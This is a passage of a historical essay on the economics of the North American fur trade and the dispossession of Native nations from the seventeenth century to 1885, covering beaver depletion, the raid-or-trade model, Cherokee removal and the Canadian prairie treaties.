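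Two historians have challenged this picture. Gilles Havard thinks the French were the masters of the upper country and used mediation to exert control. White answers that the forms of mediation were largely Native ones. Havard's view is also hard to reconcile with the cost of the gifts, since a master would not have had to pay so much, although the French could sometimes destroy a people who defied them, as in their wars against the Meskwaki. James Merrell, who studied the Pennsylvania frontier, found that go-betweens there never overcame mistrust, and he doubts that colonists and Native peoples could have lived together anywhere. White accepts that no middle ground emerged in Pennsylvania, but Merrell's wider doubts seem too sweeping, given how long the French alliance lasted.

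France was much the stronger power in Europe but seldom the stronger one on Lake Michigan. White calls this an imperialism that weakens at its edges. The French kept the peace there mostly because they lacked the means to do anything else, so we can learn little from the alliance about how they would have behaved if they had been strong enough to rule.

### What the Company paid, and what happened to the beaver

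The Hudson's Bay Company's accounts record the number of furs each post received and the goods it handed over each year. Carlos and Lewis used these accounts, along with letters between London and the factors, for their book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010) and a series of papers. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) shows how to calculate a price for furs. In 1730 York Factory took in furs with an official value of 47,656 made beaver and gave out goods and gifts worth 33,734. Native traders received about 71 made beaver in goods and gifts for every 100 in furs. This ratio can be compared between years, but it does not show that the Company cheated them.

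The price at York stayed near 70 until French traders moved inland from the post in the 1730s. By the early 1750s it had reached 115. The price of beaver was also rising in London, so French competition may not explain the whole increase. But the average London price had already risen by about two-fifths between the 1710s and the mid-1730s, and the Company had passed none of that increase on. From the mid-1730s to the early 1750s the London price rose by about another three-fifths, and the price at York rose just as fast. At Churchill, further north, the Company had no French competitors. *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999) finds that rising European prices had little effect on what the Company paid there.

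Higher prices led to more trapping. Nobody counted beaver in the eighteenth century, so Carlos and Lewis estimated their numbers from a standard model of animal populations, in which a population of size X grows each year by

aX − bX²

where a is the fastest rate at which the animals can multiply and b measures how much crowding slows them down. Growth is zero when there are no beaver and again when the country is full, at X = a/b. It is greatest halfway between, when the country is half full, and a harvest equal to that growth can go on for ever. If hunters take more, the population shrinks, and below the halfway point a smaller population also grows more slowly.

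Carlos and Lewis took their values for the model largely from modern studies of beaver and subtracted the recorded harvests. In the model, the beaver population stayed at roughly half of what the land could support until the 1730s, then fell to about a quarter. At that size it could replace only three-quarters as many animals a year as before. York Factory received about 35,000 beaver skins a year in the 1720s but averaged only 15,500 in the 1760s. Some of the missing skins must have gone to the French, but the fall was even steeper at Fort Albany, on James Bay, which averaged about 19,000 skins a year early in the century and took in only 3,600 in 1770.

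Native hunters could have responded to better prices by saving some beaver for later, but they had little assurance of catching those animals themselves. Custom forbade outsiders to trap on another group's land for trade, but allowed anyone who was hungry to kill game there, including beaver. This was sensible insurance where hunts often failed, but it also meant that another family might eat the beaver one family had spared. An earlier paper, *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993), finds that stocks declined around all three posts but that hunters took too many only around Albany and York, where the French were competing. So competition between Europeans raised Native incomes for a generation while depleting the beaver those incomes depended on.

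### Whether the trade made Native peoples dependent

People often say that European goods made Native peoples helpless, because they forgot how to live without metal and gunpowder and drank what they earned. Some Native leaders made part of this complaint themselves. Laird (1995), in *The price of empire*, describes a meeting in 1712 at which Iroquois leaders told Peter Schuyler, an envoy from New York, that before the Europeans came they had used clay pots, stone knives and bows. One beaver had once bought them a good woollen blanket, they said, but now the powder they got for a beaver was "scarce worth naming". They warned that such prices might end their alliance with the English.

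Native traders do not appear helpless in the records from York Factory. Before 1720, they spent more than 60 percent of their fur income on guns, powder, knives and other equipment. From the early 1740s, they spent only about 30 percent on equipment and a growing share on cloth, tobacco, beads and other luxuries. They would hardly have cut back on equipment first if they could not have survived without the post. They also rejected poor goods. The Company's London office wrote anxiously to its factors about quality, and told one of them to sell Brazilian tobacco to the Company's own men only if it was too damaged for Native customers to want.

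Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy*, found that Native hunters put more effort into the trade and bought more when fur prices rose. Many writers have supposed instead that hunters had fixed wants and so worked less when prices rose. Carlos and Lewis also estimate that the incomes of the northern peoples in this period compared well with those of working-class Britons.

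In 1740 York Factory traded between 458 and 494 gallons of alcohol (two of Carlos and Lewis's papers give different figures), too little to give each person in the region five small drinks a year. That figure doesn't represent the whole continent. In 1772 Choctaw chiefs in the south complained that rum was pouring into their nation "like a great Sea".

Native peoples did depend on European goods, but more narrowly than the common account suggests. Kettles and blankets probably became necessities for those who adopted them, and guns broke so often in the cold that the Company had to send out gunsmiths. The Company also paid in credit rather than cash, which, according to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, forced sellers to spend their earnings at the post where they had sold their furs. Gunpowder was the hardest thing to give up, because a people with muskets and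 no powder was vulnerable to neighbours who had both. *The Winning of the West* (White, 1978) describes how the Cree and Assiniboine used their early monopoly of guns to push the western Sioux south. The Sioux then got guns from the French and used them to drive the Omahas, Otos, Cheyennes and others off their hunting grounds.

A Native nation could bargain hard over the price of gunpowder but could not safely stop buying it. The Company could not do without its Native fur suppliers either. Before 1763, two groups of Europeans competed to sell powder, so depending on it did most Native buyers fairly little harm.

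### Disease and war

The fur trade brought peace between some Europeans and some Native peoples, but often brought disaster to others. In the 1630s the main partners of the French were the Hurons, farmers and traders who lived near Lake Huron. Epidemics killed about half of them between 1634 and 1640. The Iroquois, a league of five nations south of Lake Ontario, had lost many people to the same diseases. They attacked the Hurons to take captives to replace their dead, and to get furs, which they traded to the Dutch at Albany for guns. In 1648 and 1649 they destroyed the Huron towns, and over the next decades they drove many Algonquians west beyond Lake Michigan. White warns against treating these attacks as normal Native warfare, because European expansion helped cause them.

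The French fought the Iroquois for much of the seventeenth century. They burned villages and crops but could not conquer the Iroquois. In the late 1680s a governor of New France reported destroying more than a million bushels of Iroquois corn, although he had reason to exaggerate. In 1701 the French, the Iroquois and nearly forty other nations made peace at Montreal.

The Meskwaki, whom the French called the Fox, lived west of Lake Michigan, on the route that French traders used to reach the Sioux. They objected to the French selling guns to their enemies, and they were often at war with other allies of France. In 1712 a large party of them moved to Detroit, where fighting broke out. The French commander sided with the Meskwaki's enemies, and the French and their allies killed perhaps a thousand people. In 1730 another Meskwaki band set out to take refuge with the Iroquois. A French and allied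 force trapped them on the Illinois prairie and killed or captured most of them, and French colonists bought many of the survivors as slaves. By then French officials were openly trying to wipe out the whole nation.

The French failed to destroy the Meskwaki because they depended on their allies to do most of the fighting. Those allies had their own reasons to attack the Meskwaki, but they began to wonder which nation the French would turn on next. Some of them sheltered survivors, and in 1737 several nations asked Onontio, the French governor, to show mercy, and he granted it. The war shows that the need for trappers protected Native peoples as a group much better than it protected any one of them. The French could do without one nation's furs as long as the others kept trapping, but they could not risk frightening all of them.

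### Furs and farmland

English colonists in Virginia and New England bought furs too. In New England, an epidemic between 1616 and 1619 killed most of the people along much of the coast, and the colonists who founded Plymouth in 1620 built their town on the site of a village it had emptied. They paid off much of their debt to investors in London with beaver. Within a generation hunters had killed most of the beaver near the coast, while English families kept arriving and wanted farms. In 1637 colonists and their Native allies burned a fortified Pequot village and killed at least 400 people. In 1675 and 1676 a much larger war broke the power of most of the Native peoples of southern New England.

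Virginia's colonists grew tobacco, which exhausted the soil within a few years, and they wanted the fields that the Powhatan people had already cleared. In 1622 the Powhatans killed about 350 colonists, at least a quarter of the colony. The governor, Francis Wyatt, then aimed to expel the Powhatans and gain free use of the land for crops and livestock. This required no change in the colonists' opinion of the Powhatans, whose labour they had never much needed.

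The interests of traders and of colonists who wanted land could divide a single colony. In 1676 the planter Nathaniel Bacon led a rebellion in Virginia against the governor, William Berkeley, whom he accused of protecting Native people for the sake of the beaver trade. Bacon's followers attacked several peoples who were at peace with the colony. Berkeley's friends made money by trading with Native hunters, while many of Bacon's men would have made more by using the land if those hunters had left.

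Selling land could also weaken a Native government's authority in a way that selling furs did not. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) distinguishes ownership of land from sovereignty, the power to make and enforce the law there. A private sale is supposed to transfer only ownership. But a colonist who bought a field usually expected English law to apply to it, and if enough of his neighbours did the same, the Native government could no longer enforce its own rules on its remaining land. A hunter could sell beaver skins to the English without giving up any authority over the place where he had trapped them.

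Colonists who wanted land also came in far greater numbers than those who wanted furs, and so had more force, which complicates the comparison. By 1700 England's mainland colonies had about 250,000 people, while Canada had only about 15,000 French colonists. This difference came partly from what the colonists wanted, since a farming colony needs families and a fur post needs only a few dozen men. National character explains much less. The Virginia planters and the Hudson's Bay Company traders at York Factory were both English, and the traders were no kinder by temperament, but they worked in a place where they could not farm. French farmers seldom had to displace anyone because they settled mostly along the St Lawrence, where the villages that French explorers had seen in the 1530s had disappeared by 1603.

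### How much the rivalry mattered

On Hudson Bay, mutual profit and the uselessness of force were enough to keep the peace between the Company and its suppliers, even when the French were not competing there. France and Britain competed for furs and allies for most of this period, and their rivalry affected the price of furs. The French captured English posts on the Bay in 1686, but accepted in a 1713 treaty that the Bay was British. York Factory then had hardly any competition for about twenty years, and Churchill had none until the end of French rule. In all that time the Company did not try to conquer its suppliers. It even used its influence to stop them fighting one another, setting up separate posts for old enemies, because wars interrupted the supply of furs.

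Around the Great Lakes, the fur trade served military alliance as well as profit. In the 1690s French merchants had more beaver than they could sell, and in 1696 Louis XIV ordered most of the western posts to close. The French alliance with Native peoples continued, which suggests that it rested on more than profit. The French founded Detroit in 1701, largely to keep the English out of the interior, and went on paying for gifts and mediation. Laird argues that trade in this region had become more a matter of empire than of private gain, and that Native peoples also saw it as a sign of mutual obligation and military alliance.

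The Algonquians gave up little in trade by staying loyal to France. Laird compared prices and transport costs on both sides of the border and found that French traders generally matched their rivals from New York and Pennsylvania in price and quality. British officials admitted that their own traders cheated Native customers and that nobody controlled these traders. Even so, an Algonquian village that disliked French terms could send its furs to Oswego, the British post on Lake Ontario. Similarly, the Iroquois could make their threat of 1712 because the French would have welcomed them.

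The same competition between France and Britain put guns into the hands of the Iroquois and the Sioux and gave both empires reasons to encourage their allies to fight. It probably made the continent bloodier, even as it made each empire treat its own allies more carefully. It also didn't protect people whose land English farmers wanted, since France was too far away to help when the Powhatans and the Pequots needed a powerful ally. When France gave up Canada in 1763, the people who traded at Churchill lost little because they had never had a second buyer, but the Algonquians lost the French, who had kept giving them gifts out of fear of the British.

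## From furs to land in the United States and Canada, 1763 to 1885

The French had used gifts to keep the friendship of Canada's Native peoples, and the British learned how much this mattered when they cut the gifts back. General Jeffery Amherst, who commanded the British army in North America, completed the conquest of Canada in 1760. He regarded the gifts as bribes and saw no reason to continue them. From 1761 he reduced them and restricted gunpowder sales at the western posts, partly to save money after an expensive war and partly because he thought that people without ammunition could not fight. Hunters needed the powder to feed their families, and many concluded that the British meant to destroy them.

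In May 1763 an Ottawa leader named Pontiac besieged Detroit. Other nations joined in, and within two months they had captured eight British posts and surrounded Fort Pitt, where Pittsburgh now stands. Officers at Fort Pitt gave Delaware envoys blankets from the smallpox hospital, and Amherst recommended the same tactic in his letters. The legal scholar Kades writes in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the attackers killed at least 2,000 colonists, though one of the two histories he cites for that figure counts captives too.

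Neither side could win. The nations failed to take Detroit or Fort Pitt and no French army came to help them, but the British could not sustain a long war in the interior. London recalled Amherst that autumn. At Niagara in 1764, William Johnson, who managed the Crown's relations with the northern nations, met leaders of 24 of them and handed out presents. Pontiac made peace with him in 1766. Amherst had badly underestimated people he thought he had already beaten, and it took a war to show he was wrong. The British then grudgingly took on the French governor's role as a generous father, which preserved part of the middle ground for another generation.

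The Crown also tried to prevent the next war. In the Royal Proclamation of October 1763, it reserved the land west of the Appalachians for the Native nations and forbade colonists to settle there. Only the Crown could buy that land, and only at a public meeting with the nation that owned it. The rule protected the nations from fraudulent private buyers, but it left them with a single buyer and so without the kind of competition that had raised beaver prices at York Factory. The United States adopted the same rule in 1790. Kades thinks the rule's main purpose was to keep land cheap by stopping colonists from bidding against one another.

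### What changed after 1783

When Britain recognised American independence in 1783, it gave up its claim to the country south of the Great Lakes without consulting the Native nations who lived there. American officials treated these nations as a defeated enemy and demanded huge areas of land in the Ohio country as compensation for their wartime alliance with Britain (Windisch, 2018). The nations formed a confederacy to resist.

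George Washington told Congress in September 1783 that an Indian war could win nothing except land, which the government could buy for less and without bloodshed. Henry Knox, his secretary of war, gave Congress much the same advice in 1790. The confederacy proved them right by beating one American army that autumn and destroying another in 1791, killing more than 600 soldiers. The following year Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that he would rather send troops against the settlers intruding on Native land than fight a war on their behalf, which he reckoned would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the settlers' farms were worth.

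Windisch argues that the defeat of 1791 persuaded Americans who had feared a standing army that the republic needed one. The new army won at Fallen Timbers in 1794, where British soldiers in a nearby fort shut the gates on their fleeing Native allies. According to HistoryNet, the 1795 Treaty of Greenville brought thousands of settlers, speculators and surveyors into the Ohio country.

The British helped Native nations fight the Americans in one more war. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a new confederacy and fought beside the British in the War of 1812, until American troops killed him in 1813. At the peace talks in 1814, British negotiators demanded a permanent Native territory south of the Great Lakes, then dropped the idea. Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819. After that, no Native nation east of the Mississippi could threaten to turn to another empire, as the Iroquois had done in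 1712.

The US population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Hunters had thinned out the beaver and deer across much of the East, while cotton was making southern land far more valuable. Native families there had little left that Americans wanted to buy except their land.

Settlement also lowered the value of the land to its Native owners. Kades calls disease and the loss of game the colonists' "natural allies". Epidemics left fewer people to defend a territory, and the settlers' fields and cattle displaced the game that had made it worth defending. A nation would accept a lower price for hunting grounds that no longer fed it.

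Squatters added to the pressure. Federal law protected land that Native nations had not ceded, and from 1807 the government could use soldiers to clear it of intruders, but officials seldom did. In 1820 the smallest plot the government would sell was 80 acres, which cost $100 in cash at $1.25 an acre. That was 100 days' wages for a farm labourer in Massachusetts, so many families moved onto land without buying it. Squatters also voted, and from 1830 Congress passed a series of acts that let them buy the land they occupied at the minimum price, before anyone else could bid for it.

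Carlos and colleagues combined records of land cessions with settler population figures and found that the more settlers lived in neighbouring counties, the sooner a nation gave up its land. More buyers nearby should have strengthened the nations' position if their ownership had been secure, but these buyers could also squat, kill the game, vote and fight. The political scientist Arthur Spirling scored the language of American land agreements with Native nations from 1784 to 1911 and found that the terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century.

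### The raid-or-trade model

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney built the best-known economic model of this history. It compares what each side in a land dispute can expect from fighting with what it can expect from negotiating. The model resembles Fearon's, but it also includes the cost of negotiating and recognizes that the people who want a war may not be the ones who pay for it.

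Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers and 100 to the nation that owns it. The settlers have a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost them 20 and the nation 15. On average, then, fighting is worth 50 to the settlers and 15 to the nation, so both sides would prefer a sale at any price between 15 and 50, which is Fearon's bargaining range. They will trade as long as negotiating costs them less than the 35 that a war would destroy.

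Now suppose the settlers grow stronger and would win nine times in ten, at a cost of only 10. Fighting is then worth 80 to them and less than nothing to the nation, so they will pay no more than 20 for the land. Their growing strength therefore changes the terms of treaties first and the number of battles only later, if at all. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a similar theory on American treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land.

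Greater strength also reduces the savings from avoiding war, from 35 in the first case to 25 in the second, so a difficult negotiation that was once worth the trouble may not be any more. Anderson and McChesney think negotiation became harder as the frontier moved west. According to Shawn Regan's summary of their argument in *Raiding and Trading in the American West* (The American Conservative), most eastern nations were farmers whose neighbours recognised their boundaries. Plains nations followed the bison across land that several of them claimed, so an American who wanted to buy land might not know whom to pay. A leader who signed an agreement might also be unable to hold other bands to it.

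Finally, if distant taxpayers pay for the settlers' war, it still costs 10, but the settlers bear none of that. Fighting is then worth 90 to them, so they will offer at most 10. Only 15 remains to cover the cost of negotiating.

Anderson and McChesney use this last step to explain the wars of the later nineteenth century. When settlers had to fight for land themselves or in local militias, they had good reason to negotiate. A standing army let them leave the fighting to soldiers paid for by the whole country. It also employed officers whose promotion depended on war. In 1866 General William Sherman complained that he did not see how the army could "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

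*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) restates this part of the model in terms of group size. A small group receives the gains from fighting, and a much larger population shares the costs. For example, if a war costs $300,000 and wins land worth $100,000 for a thousand families, each family gains $100. If a million taxpayers share the bill, each pays 30 cents, which is hardly enough to make opposing the war worth the effort.

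For evidence, Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade. According to the summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the peaceful period nearer 1830. Anderson and McChesney link the reversal first to the army the United States raised for its war with Mexico in the 1840s, then to the much larger one it raised for the Civil War. They also stress how much land the government bought. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay by Thomas DiLorenzo that draws heavily on their article, puts total spending on this land at about $800 million by the twentieth century.

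Candela and Geloso test the model on an earlier period. The Acadians, French colonists on the Bay of Fundy, lived beside the Mi'kmaq for over a century without serious violence, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. France and Britain both neglected the colony, so Acadians who wanted to fight their neighbours would have had to do so at their own risk. The peace fits the model well, but the Acadians also had less to fight over than settlers in Ohio, because they farmed mostly on salt marshes that they had drained themselves and that the Mi'kmaq had little use for.

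### What the counts leave out

These counts classify a treaty as a trade, however the government obtained it. Kades thinks raid or trade is a false choice because American negotiators mixed the two. They bribed chiefs, played factions against each other, and threatened wars they hoped not to fight.

He illustrates this with a small game in which a peaceful settlement is worth 10 to the two sides together. If neither gives way, they fight a war that leaves the United States with 2 and the nation with nothing. If only the nation gives way, the United States gets 9 and the nation gets 1. If only the United States gives way, it gets 3 and the nation gets 7. Neither side wants the war, so whichever can convince the other that it will not give way takes most of the 10. The Americans had a great advantage because their negotiators were professionals. William Henry Harrison negotiated 13 treaties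 between 1803 and 1815, and Lewis Cass had a part in 22 between 1814 and 1832, while a leading chief might negotiate two or three in his life.

When the Creek leaders refused to sell their land in Georgia in the 1820s, American negotiators bribed a faction under a chief, William McIntosh, to sell it. The Creeks executed McIntosh for treason. The signed agreement still gave the government leverage, and the rightful leaders soon agreed to a sale that counts as peaceful trade in a table of treaties and battles.

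The battles are just as hard to count. The army's largest operation against Native people in the 1830s, outside Florida, was the removal of the Cherokees, which involved thousands of soldiers but no battle. In California in the 1850s, settlers killed a great many people without fighting anything a historian would list as a battle. Anderson repeats the standing-army argument in a later book, and a reviewer for the Independent Institute complains that he neglects property that governments took without paying.

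United States officials kept negotiating with Native nations after Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, but they called the results agreements. The House of Representatives resented having to pay for treaties that only the Senate could approve, and it attached a line to a spending bill that forbade any more of them. The treaty count for the 1870s is zero because of this ban.

The timing of the standing army is the weakest part of the argument. The United States had kept a regular army since the 1790s, when it built a stronger one to defeat the Ohio confederacy. After the Civil War the army shrank from 57,000 soldiers in 1867 to fewer than 30,000 in 1876, during the heaviest fighting on the Plains. According to the Hoover Institution, only 5,000 men patrolled a million square miles of the West. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that the early United States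 raised armed men besides its regulars wherever it needed them, so a small regular army is poor evidence of restraint. Commonplace's *Midget on Horseback* says the early American state "rarely seemed puny" to the Native nations.

The militias were violent too. In November 1864 Colorado volunteers attacked a Cheyenne and Arapaho camp at Sand Creek that was flying an American flag and whose people believed the army was protecting them. DiLorenzo blames the massacre on federal policy. The historian Chris Bray replies in *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (History News Network, 2010) that the killers were local men who had enlisted for 100 days, and that an army inquiry condemned them.

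Bray's objection weakens the claim about standing armies more than the claim about who pays. Californians who formed militias to hunt Native people in the early 1850s asked the federal government to cover their expenses, and in 1854 Congress agreed to repay the state more than $900,000. The settlers passed on the cost of a war without using regular soldiers. Anderson and McChesney are probably right that settlers used more violence when it cost them less, but a standing army was only one way to reduce that cost.

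### The land and American growth

Economic historians usually credit American growth partly to plentiful land and secure property rights. Carlos and colleagues object that land was plentiful because the government had taken it from Native owners, whose property rights were not secure. They also argue that the United States grew one Native cession at a time, rather than by buying Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, as the familiar map shows. In their view, those purchases bought only the exclusive right to negotiate with the nations that owned the land.

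The economic case for dispossession looks stronger because the land mattered greatly to the buyers, but weaker because much of it was already productive before they arrived. Part of what history books record as growth was therefore a change of owner. Places where many Native people lived in 1500 are densely populated today, mostly by non-Native people.

### The Cherokees follow Jefferson's advice

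As president from 1801 to 1809, Jefferson urged the eastern nations to take up farming. He believed farming would make them more prosperous, and he knew that farmers needed less land than hunters and might sell the rest. In February 1803 he described another part of the plan in a private letter to Harrison, then governor of Indiana. Government trading posts would sell goods on credit, and Jefferson would be glad to see influential leaders run up debts they could not pay, because they would then give up land to clear the debts. Private merchants' credit had the same effect. In 1805 the Choctaws ceded more than four million acres for about $50,000, of which $48,000 went to pay their debts to traders.

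The Cherokees lived mainly in Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. They took Jefferson's advice about farming, and after a large cession in 1819 they decided to stop selling land. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, invented a writing system for their language. They adopted a constitution in 1827, started a newspaper in 1828 and made it a capital crime to sell the nation's land without permission. Their richest families ran plantations, and by 1835 Cherokees enslaved about 1,600 Black people. It suited American lawyers to ignore Indian farming. In an 1810 case about Georgia land, one had told the Supreme Court that Indian title was "a mere occupancy for the purpose of hunting", as Carlos and colleagues recount.

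Successful farming put the Cherokees in more danger from Georgia. In 1802 the state had given up its claims to what are now Alabama and Mississippi. In exchange, the federal government promised to buy out the Native nations within Georgia as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Hunters might eventually have sold their land and moved west, but a nation with farms, courts and a constitution plainly meant to stay. The government had also promised the Cherokees by treaty that they could keep their land, so it could not keep both promises unless the Cherokees agreed to sell.

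Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land at the end of the 1820s. Georgia declared that state law applied there, that the Cherokee government had no authority, and that no Cherokee could testify against a white person in court. Because of the ban on testimony, a white person could rob a Cherokee farmer with little fear of punishment.

Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, refused to intervene. As a general, he had forced the Creeks to give up more than 20 million acres in 1814. He held that a state had authority over everyone inside it, and said that the Native nations would die out if they remained among white people. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by only five votes in the House. The act let the president offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for Native land in the East and set aside money to move people, but its text did not require anyone to leave.

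The Cherokees sued Georgia, but in 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that the Supreme Court could not hear the case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. In 1832, in a case brought by a missionary whom Georgia had jailed, the Court held that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it. The Cherokees had found an outside party willing to hold the United States to its treaties, but the Court relied on the president to send soldiers.

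In December 1835 federal officials signed a treaty at New Echota with a small Cherokee faction that thought further resistance was hopeless. The treaty gave the Cherokee nation $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma in exchange for everything it owned in the East. The elected Cherokee government under John Ross rejected the treaty and collected some 15,000 names against it, but the Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen drove most of the Cherokees from their homes into camps, where disease spread through the summer. The nation then travelled some 800 miles west, much of the way in winter.

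About 16,000 Cherokees had lived in the East. The usual estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards. That number began as a guess by Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who travelled with one of the parties. The demographer Russell Thornton later argued that the true figure could be about twice as high.

Native communities in Michigan came under the same policy, and some of them told the government flatly that they would not go west. Only 651 of about 8,000 people moved. The Michigan communities were no better armed than the Cherokees and had no stronger legal claim. Carlos and colleagues think they escaped removal mainly because their land was colder and poorer, so settlers wanted it less.

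### Whether removal paid

Many Georgians profited from removal. From 1832, three years before anyone signed a treaty ceding the land, the state gave away the Cherokees' farms and gold lots by lottery, and winners paid only a small fee. The federal government paid the Cherokees and the soldiers, and it could not recover the money by selling the land because the land went to Georgia. Most northern members of the House had voted against the Indian Removal Act, but their constituents helped pay for it.

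In Alabama and Mississippi, the federal government owned the land once the Creeks, Choctaws and Chickasaws had ceded it, and it sold millions of acres to planters and speculators. In Florida, Indian removal was a disaster even for those who imposed it. The Seminoles fought from 1835 to 1842. The war cost at least $30 million, and about 1,500 American soldiers died. When it ended, several hundred Seminoles were still living in the swamps.

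The economic gain to the country as a whole is much less certain. Cherokee farmers already grew corn and cotton on the land, as the Georgians who replaced them would. A ruler who lived off taxes would have had little reason to replace one set of farmers with another and lose several thousand people in the process. Assadi, a writer on AI, has called removal irrational for this kind of reason. But it was rational enough for Georgia's voters, who wanted the farms themselves rather than tax revenue from them, and no Cherokee could vote. The war of 1763 in Bengal was rational for the East India Company's servants in the same grim way.

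Other Native nations went on making treaties with the United States in large numbers after the Cherokees were removed, even though the Cherokees had done what American presidents told them to do and won in the highest American court, and it had not helped them. Removal did make signing more dangerous for leaders who favoured compromise. In June 1839 other Cherokees killed three of the men who had arranged the New Echota treaty. But a nation that refused to sign might lose its land and get nothing, and the United States could break promises with little consequence when the other side had no better offer. Americans also did not expect to need the Cherokees. The British, by contrast, kept their word to the Indian princes after the revolt of 1857 because they expected to need them again.

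By the 1850s officials could hardly have kept some of their promises even if they had wanted to. In 1851 federal agents signed 18 treaties with more than 100 California nations. The nations were to give up some 66 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost all of this land without payment. John Weller, one of California's senators, explained that some of the reserved land probably held gold. Once miners wanted it, he said, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". Fearon's model leaves out this kind of commitment problem. It covers a state that may break its word once it has grown stronger, but Weller was saying that the government could not control its own citizens.

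### War and the bison on the Plains

The nations of the Great Plains were much harder to displace. The Lakota and Comanche in particular had grown powerful by trading, raiding and hunting bison on horseback, and for decades the United States mostly left them alone. That changed when Americans wanted to cross the Plains as well as settle on them. In 1862 Congress chartered a railway to the Pacific. Much of the route crossed land that no Native nation had ceded, and Congress promised the builders that it would end Native title along the route as fast as possible.

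The Lakota and their allies could still win. They closed the main trail to the Montana goldfields, and in 1868 the government agreed to abandon its forts along the trail and guaranteed them the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota. Six years later an army expedition found gold in the hills. Prospectors rushed in, and the government tried to buy the land, then went to war when the Lakota would not sell. The Lakota and their allies destroyed much of George Custer's regiment at the Little Bighorn in 1876, but they ran short of food and ammunition. Within a year most of them had surrendered and Congress had taken the Black Hills.

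Perhaps 30 million bison lived on the Plains in 1800. Native hunters killed many for the trade in robes, and drought and horses competing for grass reduced the herds further. The final slaughter began in the early 1870s, when tanners learned to make bison hides into leather for industrial belts and the new railways could carry the hides east. A hide could fetch as much as $3.50, according to DiLorenzo, and one hunter might kill more than a hundred animals in a day. Nobody owned the herds, so hunters had even less reason to spare them than the trappers around York Factory had to spare beaver. By 1883 almost no bison were left.

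DiLorenzo treats the slaughter of the bison as a military policy to starve the Plains nations. Army officers did welcome it, and President Grant let a bill to protect the bison die in 1874. But the leather trade gave hide hunters enough reason to kill the herds without the army's encouragement. Whatever the motives, people who had lived off the herds now depended on government rations. Soldiers had spent decades trying to catch them, but now anyone could defeat them by stopping the deliveries.

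### Canada gets the land with fewer battles

The fur trade lasted longer north of the border, and so did the traders' need for Native trappers. The Hudson's Bay Company fought a violent commercial war with the North West Company of Montreal until the two merged in 1821. The merged firm had a monopoly from Labrador to the Pacific, so Native hunters lost the bargaining power that a second buyer had given them. The firm also cut its staff by more than half and gave fewer gifts.

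George Simpson, who ran the Company in North America, now tried to save the beaver. He set quotas and moved trappers away from depleted districts, since the Company could expect to sell any animal it spared later. But he ordered his men to trap out the beaver around the Snake River, which Americans were likely to take over, so that American trappers would have no reason to come. Whether Simpson acted on an encompassing interest or as a roving bandit depended only on whether he expected to keep the district.

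By the 1860s Canadian politicians wanted the prairies for farms and feared that the United States would take them first. In 1869 the Company agreed to give up Rupert's Land, the vast territory that drained into Hudson Bay, in return for £300,000 and a twentieth of the fertile land. Canada took it over in 1870. Neither the Company nor Canada had consulted the inhabitants. The Métis of the Red River, a people of mixed Native and European descent, set up their own government under Louis Riel and forced Canada to negotiate. They won a new province, Manitoba, and a promise of 1.4 million acres, though their families never managed to keep most of that land.

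Canada still had to deal with the First Nations, who had never sold their land to the Company. At treaty talks in 1874, a Saulteaux leader told the Canadian negotiators that his people should have the £300,000. Between 1871 and 1877, Canada signed seven numbered treaties that covered the farmland from western Ontario to the Rocky Mountains. In the government's version, the nations gave up their land in return for reserves of up to a square mile for each family of five, small yearly payments, tools and seed. Many of their leaders believed they had agreed only to share the land. Cree negotiators in 1876 also won a promise of help during famine.

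Canada preferred treaties largely because war was expensive. By a common estimate, the United States was spending about $20 million a year on its wars in the West, more than the whole Canadian budget. Canada also sent its police west in 1874, before most of the settlers arrived, and so avoided much of the squatting and revenge killing that drew American soldiers into wars. Candela and Geloso suggest that the earlier peace held partly because Britain, which managed relations with Indigenous nations until 1867, would also have had to pay for any war. They say that relations deteriorated rapidly after Canada became self-governing.

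In British Columbia the authorities mostly assigned land to settlers without treaties, so the lack of war doesn't show that the bargains were fair. On the prairies, much of the pressure on Indigenous nations to submit came from hunger, whereas further south it came from the army. The bison had gone from the Canadian side by 1879, largely because of hunting in the United States, and the nations that had signed treaties to get help in a famine now needed it.

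Canadian officials used food to make people obey. They refused rations to bands that had not signed a treaty, and Big Bear, a Cree leader who had held out for better terms since 1876, signed in December 1882 because his followers were starving. They also closed the food depot in the Cypress Hills, near the American border, to force thousands of people to move to reserves farther north. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald assured Parliament in 1882 that his agents were saving money by withholding food until people were on the verge of starvation. Withholding food cost less than a war and required few soldiers.

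In March 1885 the Métis of the Saskatchewan valley, who feared losing their land a second time, rose under Riel. Some of Big Bear's men, against his wishes, killed nine people at Frog Lake, among them an official who had been strict about rations. The unfinished Canadian Pacific Railway brought the first troops west in about two weeks, whereas Canadian and British troops had needed three months to reach the Red River in 1870. Some 5,000 troops took part, and they defeated the Métis at Batoche in May.

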